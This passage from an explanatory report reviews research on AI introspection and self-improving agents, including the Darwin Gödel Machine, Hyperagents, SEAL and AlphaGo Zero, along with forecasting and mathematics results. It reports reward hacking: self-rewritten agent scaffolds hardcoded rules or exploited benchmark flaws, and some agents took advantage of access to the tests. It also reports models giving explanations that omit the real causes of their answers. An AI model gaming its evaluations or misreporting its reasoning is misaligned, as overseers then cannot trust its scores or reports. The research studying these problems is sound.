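They also identified the responsible attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Gate heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and router heads influenced which position it named. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at a second position, the model usually named the second position. This is good evidence that the answers depended on the internal change. However, the accuracy figures may be inflated, because the researchers kept only the concepts that models had located best in earlier trials. With one set of labels, Llama 3.1 8B also reported an injection in 87 percent of the trials that had none.

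A model that locates an injection might still be detecting something unusual rather than inspecting its own state. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often described these prompts as injected thoughts, and did not reliably distinguish them from injections even when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a separate answer.

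Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents facts about its own states instead of merely reacting to them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some size, and it might always be right, but few people would say it was examining itself. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's conditions.

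The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean. The content of a system's report about itself matters more than the definition when asking what would make the system more capable. A signal that something is unusual could prompt a system to check its work, but wouldn't identify which step was wrong.

Rubin and colleagues add that injections may be unusually easy to find. Even in an untrained OLMo network with random parameters, their probe located the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time. The trained model's own accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent when they made the alteration six layers later. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model could report something subtler, such as why it preferred one plan to another.

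### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested self-knowledge by training one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and training a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the second lacked. But it did poorly at predicting features of long outputs, such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of itself.

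Song and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. After controlling for similarity, Song and colleagues found no further advantage in models' reports about their own knowledge of language. They used models that had not been specially trained to predict themselves, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

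Singh and colleagues note that Binder's model could also have predicted itself by simulation. It might internally produce the answer it would give and then describe it, much as you can predict your order at a restaurant by imagining the menu. This is real inside information, but anyone with a copy of a digital system can get the same information by running the copy.

A larger test gives little sign of self-knowledge in models that have not been trained for it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They asked each model to predict how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions. The figures are average correlations with its actual behavior, where 1 is perfect:

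| Information provided | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same model asked about AI in general |
| The model's past behavior | 0.19 | 0.28, another model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same model asked about AI in general |

The best of these self-predictions accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in behavior (a correlation of 0.24, squared). Models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI systems in general. Stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were better at predicting how AI systems behave but not at saying how they themselves differed. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI.

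Tasks with many steps were harder to predict because the models saw only the opening situation. Poor predictions on these tasks may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction. On some tests, the models also behaved so alike that they had little individual behavior to predict. But they differed considerably on others, so their similarity can't explain the overall result.

### Whether stated reasons match the real causes

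When a model explains its answer, the explanation may leave out what caused the answer to change. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) by inserting words into questions. One example asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If a model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" after the researchers insert the word "secretly", the insertion caused the change. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly".

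The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned the insertion. The correlation was close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which were about as likely to mention an insertion that had made no difference as one that had changed their answer.

Cheah and colleagues then rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion only when it had changed the answer. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.664. If half of the insertions change the answer and both kinds of mistake are equally common, the share of causes that an explanation omits is

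(1 − 0.664) / 2 ≈ 17 percent

With a correlation of zero, the same assumptions give 50 percent. The true omission rate depends on how often the model mentions insertions at all. Other kinds of influence may be harder to identify than an inserted word.

When the researchers trained the models only to predict which insertions would change their answers, the predictions became accurate, but the models still did not mention those insertions in their explanations. The rewarded models did well on new sets of questions but mostly failed to identify a different kind of influence, such as a suggestion from the user.

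### Training models to report accurately

Training can also change the behavior that a model is learning to describe, which could make its explanations out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can change along with its behavior. They trained models on explanations of how an earlier version behaved, while also training them to keep behaving much as before. Where behavior still changed, the models' explanations matched the new behavior, rather than the old behavior they were trained to describe, 63 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the task.

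The effect disappeared when the researchers stopped holding the behavior steady. In the models that showed the effect, when a change to the activations shifted an answer, it also shifted the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. These models seem to have learned to explain an answer with much of the same computation that produced it.

Models can report accurately on themselves without any training in self-report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products on behalf of fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and less about its price. The researchers set these preferences at random and never stated them, so the model had to learn them from examples of choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight each character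 gave to each feature.

They used two correlations. One compared the model's choices with the preferences it was supposed to learn, and the other, which they call faithfulness, compared its stated weights with its actual choices:

| Training step | Quality of choices | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By step 1,000, the model had largely learned the task but could not describe what it had learned. Its choices improved only a little after that, while its descriptions became much more accurate. A developer who tested the model at step 1,000 would have concluded that it had little insight into its own choices.

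The improvement came as the network began storing the preferences in earlier layers. By step 3,000, they were about five or six layers earlier, where the parts of the network that produce descriptions may be better able to use them. The researchers tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model that normally gave inaccurate reports. When they restricted training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

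Models of every size in the Qwen3 family learned to make good choices, but under ordinary training only the 32-billion-parameter model also learned to describe its choices well. The 4-billion and 8-billion versions tended to report the opposite of the truth. So self-report can improve with scale, at least for simple preferences learned in training. However, describing a stored preference is easier than observing a line of reasoning as it happens.

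### What introspection adds to performance

An accurate self-report makes a system more capable only if it helps the system do something better. Lindsey found one useful case, which resembles the choice-blindness experiments. Lindsey asked a model to say whatever word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident.

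But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the replaced reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model was apparently comparing the word with its own earlier activations. This could help a model resist users who fake its replies to get it to follow a harmful request, but it is not a way to reason better.

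Introspection might also help with calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy. Lindsey cites research showing that larger models already assign reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to their answers when the question is in the right format. An ordinary program can read those probabilities, so the model does not have to describe its own uncertainty.

Models' reports of their own uncertainty can reflect their style of answering. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) counted how often 14 models reported having an answer on the tip of their tongue. The counts ranged from 4 to 1,468 across models, while a corresponding count based on their behavior ranged only from 132 to 521. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each of six of the models would get wrong. The failure rate of the other five models on the same question predicted this better than any probe of the model's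 own activations. A system may therefore learn more about where it is likely to be wrong by consulting other systems than by examining itself.

These experiments provide little direct evidence that introspection improves problem solving, calibration or self-correction. Most of the research measures whether a model's reports about itself are accurate, not whether the model can use them to improve its answers. Lindsey suggests that introspection could help models find flaws in their reasoning.

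Researchers could test whether detecting its own states helps a model to reason by suppressing the gate heads that Zou and colleagues described. They could give the model ordinary problems in mathematics or forecasting and see whether its scores fell further than when they suppressed the same number of other heads. A larger fall would be evidence that detecting its own states helps the model to reason, provided the gate heads serve no other function that the problems require.

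## Experiments on agents that rewrite themselves

Agents that edit their own scaffolds have raised their scores on programming tests, in some cases by 30 percentage points or more. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof before making any change, whereas the recent systems make a change, test it and record the result. Their underlying models do not change, so any gain must come from the scaffold.

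### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a deliberately simple coding agent. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them. The system then went through the following loop 80 times:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and many working offspring lower it, but the chance never falls to zero.
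2. **Diagnose failures.** The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and builds the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to 200.
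5. **Store.** Every agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The problems came from two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix issues in existing Python projects, often by changing several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages and mostly requires new code in a single file.

The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on all of Polyglot. The gain was larger on the small set of Polyglot problems that guided the search, from 14 to 38 percent. Some of that larger gain probably came from choosing an agent that happened to suit those problems.

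Many of the useful edits were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a model to pick the best one, which takes more computation per problem. Two of the steps that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, so a system that discarded every change that lowered the score would have missed them.

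The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Sakana AI, which developed the system, states on its page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system improves more with more computing power, but the paper does not establish whether it would have kept improving in a longer run.

### What self-editing and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed. Dividing the points lost by the full system's gain shows how much of the gain depended on each part:

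| Version | SWE-bench subset | Share of gain lost | Polyglot subset | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | | 38.0% | |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 37% | 28.0% | 42% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 34% | 30.0% | 33% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 90% | 14.0% | 100% |

The best test of recursive self-improvement is the version in which the original agent makes every edit, so the agents change but the editor never improves. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so having improved agents do the editing accounts for a little over a third of the gain. Improved editors also made fewer mistakes that left new agents unable to edit code. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents could still do so, compared with 32.5 percent when the editor stayed the same.

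The last row makes the archive look almost indispensable because it shows a weak alternative, which continues from the latest agent even when the last edit made it worse. A human programmer would go back to an earlier version. The version that always edits the best agent so far can do this too, and it loses only about a third of the gain.

These figures have no error margins. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point difference there is unlikely to be pure chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar check for SWE-bench.

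### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit. This limit matters less in programming than in a field such as poetry, because an agent that gets better at writing code also gets better at editing itself, while one that gets better at writing poetry does not.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that can rewrite the whole program, including its own code. People still set the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing which agents to modify next.

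In coding, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the whole of Polyglot, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers also tried two other jobs. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced on rewards for walking forward, and the final test required a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. The median scores over five runs, on tasks kept out of the search, were:

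| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The scores of zero in paper review exaggerate the improvement, because the starting agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format. Tossing a coin would get about half of the decisions right, so the improvement in judgment is closer to a rise from 0.5 to 0.71. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either job. This suggests that hyperagents can replace the human work of adapting the system, but it doesn't show that they do it better.

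The researchers then tested whether hyperagents had learned something general about making improvements by giving those from the paper-review and robotics runs a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The meta agents, which make the improvements, could no longer change themselves, and each had 50 rounds to improve the task agent. The median gain was 0.630, compared with zero for the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

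The useful additions included a program that tracked scores across versions and a memory for lessons learned. One hyperagent noted that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine the two.

Here too, the starting agents scored zero because of their output format, so part of the 0.630 came from fixing the format. The head start also shrank. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

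Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The tasks, the scoring and the underlying models stayed fixed. The experiments show that the ability to make improvements can itself improve, but not whether *r* in the growth model is above 1.

### The successors of 2026

Later work mostly aimed to make the search more efficient. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a possible parent by how well all its descendants have done, as well as by its own score. Live-SWE-agent, described by Ren and colleagues, changes its tools while working on a problem.

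*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the editor better evidence. Earlier systems usually based each edit on one failed attempt. This system can also compare one agent's attempts at different problems, which helps to distinguish a lasting weakness from a chance failure, or two agents' attempts at the same problem, so that the one that failed can learn from the one that succeeded. Removing the first kind of comparison lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2 to 79.7 percent. Without the second kind, it fell to 74.6 percent.

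| System | Underlying model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 problems | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 problems | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 problems | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot, all 225 problems | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 problems | 50.8% | 77.9% |
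| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 problems | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Darwin's 50.0 percent and Mendel's 78.3 percent come from different underlying models, starting scaffolds and sets of problems, so comparing them would be a mistake. Mendel's starting agent scored 68.3 percent before any self-editing, well above Darwin's best. Comparing Huxley with Mendel is much fairer, because both used the same model, starting agent and problems, and each made 200 evaluations and 24 edits.

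Even so, Mendel's five-point lead on SWE-bench is a difference of three problems out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeated runs. The SWE-bench search took 96 hours on eight H100 processors, or about 770 processor-hours, and the Polyglot search took about 320.

Mendel's results on other problems are more encouraging. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved from 16.7 to 26.7 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro without further editing, while Huxley's agent fell to 13.3 percent. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 75.0 percent in the scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench and 45.0 percent in the starting scaffold. Some of the edits therefore also helped with a different model and on different problems.

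### A better scaffold or a newer model

An agent can do nothing without its frozen model, so removing the model is not an informative form of the removal test. It is more useful to ask how much an owner would gain by putting a better model in the original scaffold.

The Darwin experiments had opposite results on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the original scaffold's score of 19.0 percent. With the evolved scaffold, the newer model scored 59.5 percent. The original editing tool probably limited performance on large projects so much that a better model didn't help.

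Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the original agent's score on Polyglot from 14.2 to 32.0 percent, which was higher than the 30.7 percent o3-mini reached after 80 rounds of self-editing. The evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and 1.2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Most of the scaffold changes found on Polyglot seem to have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

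Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, provide a more careful comparison, with twelve runs of each method and a final test on new problems. Their own search method predicts from the text of an edit whether it is worth testing. They compared it with a Huxley-style search using the same number of evaluations:

| | HumanEval+ | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 81.2% | 22.0% |
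| GPT-4o after Huxley-style search | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o after predictive search | 87.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original scaffold | 82.3% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Huxley-style search | 86.5% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 after predictive search | 86.6% | 65.2% |

On Polyglot, changing the model added 35 points, while these searches added 4 to 8. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises on which both models already did well, changing the model added 1 point and searching added 4 to 6. The two models date from August 2024 and September 2025, so about a year of ordinary model development raised the score on the harder benchmark several times as much as self-editing did. The two gains can add together, since the newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also improved with self-editing.

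### Overfitting and extra attempts

A rewritten agent may score higher because it has learned peculiarities of the test, or because it uses more computation on each problem. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separated these effects with the equation

total gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

To measure the effect of extra computation, the original scaffold was given as much computation as the rewritten one used. To measure overfitting, every shortcut that could be found in the rewritten scaffold was disabled, and the fall in its score was recorded. For example, a small Qwen model gained 27 points on SWE-bench, of which about 6 came from overfitting, 6 from extra computation and 15 from neither.

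Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and editing method tested, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, 54 percent of the gain came from overfitting and 14 percent from extra computation. At most the remaining 32 percent was general improvement, because some shortcuts may have escaped detection.

One extreme shortcut appeared in a simulated household game, where a scaffold grew to 503 lines of fixed rules and reached a perfect score without ever calling the model. Another appeared on a multiple-choice mathematics test, where 21 questions included an option saying that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time, and all three editing methods found the pattern. On new questions from the same test, one rewritten agent got 53 out of 53 right when that option was available and 22 out of 71 when it wasn't.

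Testing on new problems would not have fully exposed this trick, since the new questions had the same flaw. The gains on SWE-bench shrank less, with at least half of each significant gain remaining after the corrections. But in two of those cases, the rewritten scaffold did worse than the original on new SWE-bench problems. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model that Ding and colleagues tested, gained nothing on SWE-bench from rewriting its own scaffold.

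Repeated attempts are a strong rival to self-editing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave both approaches five tries per problem on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. The average scores of three models were:

| Method | No access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
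| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five attempts, then choose one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Rewritten scaffold, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Repeated attempts benefit greatly from access to the tests, because the system can submit an answer that passes. But repeated attempts were also ahead when the models had to judge their own answers. When the researchers developed the scaffold on some of the tasks and tested it on the others, the average stayed at 63.2 percent.

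Neither study tested the Darwin Gödel Machine or its successors, so the studies' percentages don't apply directly to those systems. But the same questions arise, particularly because the best Darwin agents made several attempts at each problem. Giving Huxley and Mendel equal search budgets doesn't answer those questions, since a finished agent might still use more computation per problem than the agent it started from.

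### Where rewriting the scaffold helps

Self-editing was much more useful in long, unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores depend on how far the player gets and how many actions it takes compared with people. With the same limit on actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could write to its memory and 77.5 when it could also change its tools and other parts of the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The models wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive screens.

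The researchers suggest that games left more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, where a command line and a short prompt are enough for most problems a model can solve. Games also give detailed feedback at every stage. But each scaffold adapted to a single game, so the gains are closer to learning on the job than a general increase in ability. A newer model was again a strong alternative, since the developers of the memory-writing scaffold report perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.0.

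The model also limits what a better scaffold can achieve. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had one frozen DeepSeek model both play text games and rewrite its own scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold improved progress by 15 to 39 percentage points in four moderately difficult games but gave no benefit in the hardest, which was beyond the model's ability. Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play and left it on during rewriting. This kept extra reasoning during play from inflating the gain, but the scaffold could have stored the results of reasoning that the model was not allowed to do while playing.

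### Why the test of success matters

All these systems improve only as far as the score measures what their developers want. Even a fair test can mislead if the system uses it to choose among many versions. Suppose 80 agents are equally good, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 problems. The standard deviation of their scores is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

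The best of 80 such scores will typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 65 percent. The search would appear to have gained 15 points even though no agent had improved. Retesting the winner on new problems removes this false gain, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reduces it by testing its strongest agents on more problems.

New problems don't help if the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a reliable subset of SWE-bench, with problems that people had checked were solvable. But in February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

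If a model remembers a solution, the original and rewritten agents may both score higher, so the final score is more misleading than the gain from rewriting. A test that rejects correct solutions can misdirect the search for better edits, causing it to discard a good edit or keep one that makes the agent's answers look more like the expected solution without making them more correct.

One response is to improve the tests along with the agents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, developed a system in which the evaluators evolve too. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the work as preliminary and says that longer searches are necessary. Such a system could replace tests that agents have learned to exploit, but it still needs some outside check that the new evaluators reward real success. Otherwise, agents and evaluators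 could evolve toward a standard that nobody wants.

### Systems that change their own parameters

A system can also change the model itself. The best-known example is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, such as a list of the passage's implications. An ordinary learning procedure then uses this material to update the model's parameters. In a separate training step, the researchers reward the model when its material improves its later answers, so it learns to write more useful material.

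They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about passages that it could no longer see:

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |

About half of SEAL's 13.5-point gain over training on the passage alone came from learning to write better notes. After this learning, the small model's notes were about as useful to it as those of a much larger model. SEAL is a form of self-modification, but the model controlled only the training material, while the researchers designed the learning procedure and the outer loop. It therefore shows only a limited form of recursive self-improvement.

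The updates also damaged earlier learning, so the model's answers about earlier passages became less accurate as it studied later ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because new and old knowledge share the same parameters. The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an earlier agent if an edit goes wrong. A model like SEAL can do the same only if someone has saved its old parameters, and restoring them erases whatever it has learned since.

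## What the record of systems in use shows

Most experiments that change one property of a system and hold the rest steady use short tests. AI systems have also matched or beaten people at longer and more valuable work, such as forecasting world events and settling open problems in mathematics. Nobody varied one property at a time in those cases, so the reasons for their success are harder to identify. A Go program from 2017 is a rare exception, because its makers measured its strength with one part switched off.

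### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search algorithm. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. The search algorithm used these outputs to explore the most promising moves and replies, applied the network to the resulting positions, and chose the move that then looked best.

Google DeepMind (2017) reports that the program it built learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The network and the search together usually chose better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices, along with the winner of each game. The better network then strengthened the search, and the cycle repeated.

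The researchers also rated the finished network without any search, on the Elo scale that chess and Go players use:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

If a player's rating is *D* points below an opponent's, the player can expect to win this share of games:

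1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The network alone was rated 2,130 points below the full program, which implies that it would win about one game in 210,000. Nobody could check a figure that extreme, but the gap is clearly very large.

Without looking ahead, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, but it would still have lost to the best human players, who were rated a little under 3,700. The full program was rated roughly 1,500 points above them. Removing the search lowered its rating by 2,130 points, so by this measure search accounts for about 1.4 times the lead. Removing the trained network instead would also have eliminated the lead, since earlier Go programs that searched without one had reached only amateur level. The two shares add up to far more than the whole lead because search and the network each made the other more useful.

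Search is mostly a scale advantage, since it uses more computation on each move. The network contributes reasoning quality, because choosing better moves to examine makes the same amount of search more productive. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, although both programs used search.

The ratings also give a rough idea of how much AlphaGo Zero gained by avoiding human habits. AlphaGo Master used much the same learning method but started from records of human games. Its rating was 327 points lower than AlphaGo Zero's, a gap less than a sixth as large as the gain from search. The gap may also have had other causes, such as Master's hand-designed inputs.

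AlphaGo Zero is an early case of a system whose improvements helped produce further improvements, though a fixed procedure made all the changes. Its progress slowed during its 40-day training run. It passed AlphaGo Lee after about three days, matched AlphaGo Master after about three weeks, and gained another 327 Elo points by the end.

Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are exact. A program can work out the consequences of any move and can always determine who won. A forecaster can't run real events forward thousands of times to see what happens.

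### Forecasting contests

In September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and another AI system came second, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

Part of a bot's success in the Cup can come from answering every question. The platform that runs the Cup also enters simple bots. One finished 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025, and another finished 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Among forecasters with high participation, who answered most of the questions, they ranked 37th of 51 and 33rd of 54. They therefore beat all of the hundreds of entrants who took part less, but finished below the middle of the group that took part as much as they did. The September winners must have had some further advantage, because they also beat the people who took part most.

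Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but was 20 points in spring 2025. The scores are logarithmic. If one side gives the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question 50 percent, the other leads by 20 points if it gives 61 percent and by 0.26 points if it gives 50.1 percent.

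Metaculus reports that in the spring round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, while the professionals answered 99 of them. The bots therefore had a clear scale advantage in coverage. Averaging gave neither side a scale advantage in this comparison, because both were teams of ten. The bot team was picked from the top of the leaderboard, which may have favored the bots slightly if the leaderboard included the questions that the professionals answered.

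Bots could already read quickly and run in many copies in 2025, when they trailed by 20 points, so those advantages can't explain the improvement by themselves. Developers changed the models and the scaffolds, which may have helped the bots make better use of the same speed and memory.

Surveys of the bots' developers provide limited evidence about the scaffolds. After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus named two best practices, combining several forecasts and reviewing the bot's reasoning on past questions by hand. Combining forecasts reduces noise but takes more computation. Reviewing past reasoning improves the prompts and the scaffold, but people did this work, so it was not self-modification. In the fall 2025 round, Metaculus found that scaffold choices made a much larger difference once everyone was using frontier models. Only 39 developers answered that survey, and 29 of them had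 won prizes. Developers who average forecasts may also be more careful in other ways, so the surveys can't show how many points averaging adds.

Information is another possible explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) covers a benchmark that compares AI systems directly with superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model on that benchmark had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

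Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions. A system that repeated the price would do well without any reasoning of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how many forecasters did better than the price. Of the 527 tested by August 11, 442 scored worse. None beat the price by a statistically convincing margin after correcting for the large number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters.

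So when a system matches superforecasters on market questions, it is mostly because both stay close to the market price, which already combines many people's judgments. This is weak evidence that either reasons better. A stronger test would withhold the price or use questions that have no market.

Developers can also improve calibration with a simple formula. If events that a bot gives an 80 percent chance happen only 70 percent of the time, its developer can lower those forecasts to 70 percent. Average scores don't show how much of the bots' progress came from such corrections. Researchers could apply the bias-information-noise model to the forecasts question by question to estimate how much each of the three factors contributes to the remaining differences between bots and professionals.

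### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and most mathematicians agreed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for arbitrarily large *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to the Mathematical Association of America, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then improved the result to a δ above 0.014.

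In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the proof and comment on how the model found it. Erdős's grid corresponds to the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more prime numbers to produce equal distances. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems.

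Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people could miss this. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose a single different number system and use larger and larger sets of points from it, which gives exactly Erdős's result again whichever system one chooses. A mathematician who tried this would see no sign that changing the number system helps, and no reason to try a sequence of them.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says a human discoverer would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, consider other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant parts of an advanced branch of number theory. He credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

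Breadth of knowledge seems to have mattered a good deal, and holding two fields in one memory is an advantage of scale. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, two of the number theorists among the nine, had never heard of the problem before the model solved it, and the people who worked on it mostly came from another field. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) likewise attributes the result to methods from a neighboring area that specialists in the problem did not usually use.

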